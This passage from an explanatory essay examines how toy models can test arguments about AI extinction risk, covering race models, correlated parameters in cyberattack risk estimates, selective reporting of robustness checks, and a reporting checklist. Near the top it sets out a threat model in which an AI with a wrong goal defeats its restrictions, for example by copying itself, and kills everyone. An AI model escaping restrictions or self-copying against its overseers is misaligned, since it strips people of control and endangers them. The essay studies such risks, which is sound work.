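| People will specify their values imperfectly | Ideas such as "human" and "harm" that are not ready-made items in the model |
| A wrong goal gives an AI reason to disrupt its surroundings | Surroundings that the AI can alter or take apart almost entirely |
| Extreme disruption would kill everyone | Outcomes that represent human extinction |
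| Restrictions will fail against a powerful enough AI | At least one of: others who react to it, the ability to copy itself, restrictions that are part of the world it can alter, or effects its designer did not foresee |

The modeller must also have tried to represent the real situation with reasonable accuracy, rather than, for example, making up a number for the Moon's speed. Finally, a rigorous proof requires a model simple enough for experts to find a strategy for the AI and show that it is near-optimal.

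The real world meets every condition except the last, while simple decision problems meet the last but usually lack several of the others. Kovarik and colleagues think that each condition makes a model more complex, so a model that meets all of them may be too complex to analyse. The alternative is to experiment with increasingly powerful AI, which would create the danger being studied. They conclude that existing scientific methods might be unable to show whether the risk of extinction by AI is real.

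They expect the complexity to add up, but nobody has shown that the simplest model meeting all the conditions is too complex to analyze. They also acknowledge that researchers could divide the argument into parts and study each with a manageable model. A model of one premise can refute that premise even if it doesn't cover the others.

The conditions apply to one argument about a single AI with the wrong goal, so a race model does not have to meet them. The same method can still be used on arguments about races. One could argue that competition makes laboratories less careful, that less care makes a disaster more likely, and that the disaster would kill everyone. The 2013 race model defines the chance of disaster as 1 minus the winner's level of safety. It can therefore be used to test the first premise, but it assumes the second. It cannot be used to test the third, because the model would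 be the same if the disaster killed nobody.

### Parameters that move together

More detailed models also have problems. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop with 22 experts about estimating risks from advanced AI, mainly from its use in cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. It reports that most current models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping that software avoid detection.

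Suppose an attack has five steps, and for each step we think the chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 90%. If the five chances are independent, the attack succeeds 3% of the time. If they are all 10% or all 90%, depending on how capable the AI is, it succeeds 30% of the time, even though each step's average chance is 50% in both cases.

Modelling the links between parameters takes a lot of work, because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Estimating each link may add more uncertainty than it removes. Jackson and colleagues see this as a practical reason to keep models small.

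They also criticise static models, which describe one line of attack against a fixed defence. Real attackers and defenders change tactics, sometimes within hours. Modellers can let each side respond to the other, but this adds parameters and uncertainty. They can also keep the model simple and update it often, or simulate attackers and defenders as separate agents. The race models in which teams choose their level of safety only once are also static.

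Jackson and colleagues recommend using several models and mention Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have predicted well. This works for weather because forecasters learn quickly whether they were right. Models of extinction have no such record of predictions, so their weights would be another judgement. Testing parts of a model is more practical. For example, researchers can measure how much access to an AI improves novices' performance on a hacking task, and compare that with the figure in the model.

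The amount of evidence a model needs also depends on its use. A model that covers only some of the ways harm could occur gives something closer to a minimum for the total risk. Such a model may be good enough for comparing safeguards, but not for declaring a system safe.

In 2020, S. J. Beard, Thomas Rowe and James Fox published a review of ten methods for estimating the likelihood of existential hazards. They judged each method on its rigour, handling of uncertainty, accessibility to researchers with few resources, and usefulness for communication and policy. They found no single best method, but they found that people often cite poorly made estimates when better ones are available.

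Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, replied that same year that easier methods generally give worse results. He added that decisions only sometimes require a probability, so analysts should start from the decision. Toy models are among the easiest methods. Baum's second point suggests that they are most useful for ranking options when the ranking does not depend on unmeasured values.

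### Choosing which checks to report

Even honest checks can mislead if a modeller reports only the ones that succeeded. AI tools make such selective reporting easier, because an agent can run hundreds of variants in the time a person needs to run one.

*Optimal Editorial Screening Under Cheap Testing*, by the economist Gabriel Sekeres, calculates how selection affects evidence when an author runs many checks and submits the favourable ones. Suppose a check supports a robust conclusion 80% of the time and a fragile one 20% of the time, and that we start 50% confident that the conclusion is robust.

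| What a reader learns | Confidence that the conclusion is robust |
|---|---|
| Three checks chosen at random all succeeded | 98% |
| One check chosen at random succeeded | 80% |
| The author ran 20 checks and found at least three that succeeded | 56% |

A fragile conclusion passes at least three of 20 checks 79% of the time, so three successes chosen for reporting are very weak evidence that a conclusion is robust. One success on a check that somebody else picked is stronger evidence. Sekeres therefore proposes that editors pick checks at random from a list fixed before anyone sees the results. His calculation assumes that the checks are independent and that the list of reasonable ones is finite. Editors could use this method for parameter values, but the list of equations someone might reasonably try has no obvious end. An author who writes the list can also leave out checks that the conclusion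 might fail.

Sekeres's note builds on a working paper he wrote with the statistician Nic Fishman. In *Editorial Screening when Science is Cheap*, a blog summary of that paper, dyb reports that an AI agent reproduced a study's main analysis in 14 minutes, compared with at least 40 hours for a person. If analyses became that much faster, a journal would have to raise its requirement from 50 checks per paper to about 7,000 to keep the share of false findings at 5%. Fishman and Sekeres reportedly offer that number as a sign that counting checks no longer works, not as a target.

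In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026), AI agents re-analysed 324 finance papers under two safeguards. One agent fixed the list of alternative analyses before any agent estimated them, and no agent could read published criticism of the paper it was analysing. A toy modeller can adapt the first safeguard by writing down the parameter ranges and alternative equations before the first run.

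*Phantom Evidence* (2026) argues that authors should disclose how many analyses they tried. It concedes that an author who does so may fare worse in review than a competitor who stays silent, so editors must agree not to count disclosure against anyone. When a reasonable alternative changes the result, *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) suggests that authors either explain why the alternative does not suit their case or admit that the conclusion depends on their choice.

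An automated check can also raise false alarms. In *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026), AI tools flagged 55 of 579 published findings as possibly fragile. Experts examined ten of these and found that nine did not change in an important way under a defensible alternative analysis. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) warns against automatically judging research by robustness checks and similar signs of quality. That warning applies to toy models too, since a model can pass every check its builder thought of and still leave out recovery or permanent disasters.

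*Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) points out that programmers can safely produce code quickly because they can test whether it works, whereas a scientific claim needs a test against nature. Running a toy model more times does not provide that test, because it tests only the model.

### What to report

The table lists what a report on a toy model should contain and fills in each entry for the 2013 race model. The example is the claim that a race to build AI becomes more dangerous as teams learn more about capabilities.

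| Item to report | Entry for the race model |
|---|---|
| Kind of claim, and what would defeat it | A direction. One allowed case with the opposite sign defeats it. |
| Real quantity behind each parameter, and its source | Enmity between teams, and the range of their capabilities relative to the speed gained by dropping precautions. Nobody has measured either. |
| Every check, including failures, and who chose it | Knowing nothing is never worse, for any allowed values. Learning rivals' capabilities as well as one's own reduces danger for some values. |
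| Driving assumption, and the change that reverses the result | The team with the highest score always wins. With enough luck, learning rivals' capabilities makes the race safer. |
| Links between parameters, and changes over time | Capabilities are independent, and teams choose their safety once. |
| Possible errors in the calculation | The formulas are exact, so the length of a time step cannot distort them. |
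| Evidence that the mechanism operates | The 2026 experiment gives none, because players always saw each other's progress. |
| Decision the result can inform | It gives regulators a reason to study the effects of disclosure before requiring it. |

The original claim fits in one sentence: the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the greater the danger. A version that matches the table is longer:

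In one model, teams choose their level of safety once and the highest score always wins. The race is never more dangerous when nobody knows any team's capability than when teams know their own or everyone's. If teams already know their own capability, learning their rivals' can make the race more or less dangerous, depending on how much they mind losing and how far their capabilities can differ. If luck also affects who wins, learning rivals' capabilities usually makes the race safer, unless a small lead almost guarantees victory. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI companies, so the model does not show whether publishing their capabilities would raise or lower the risk.
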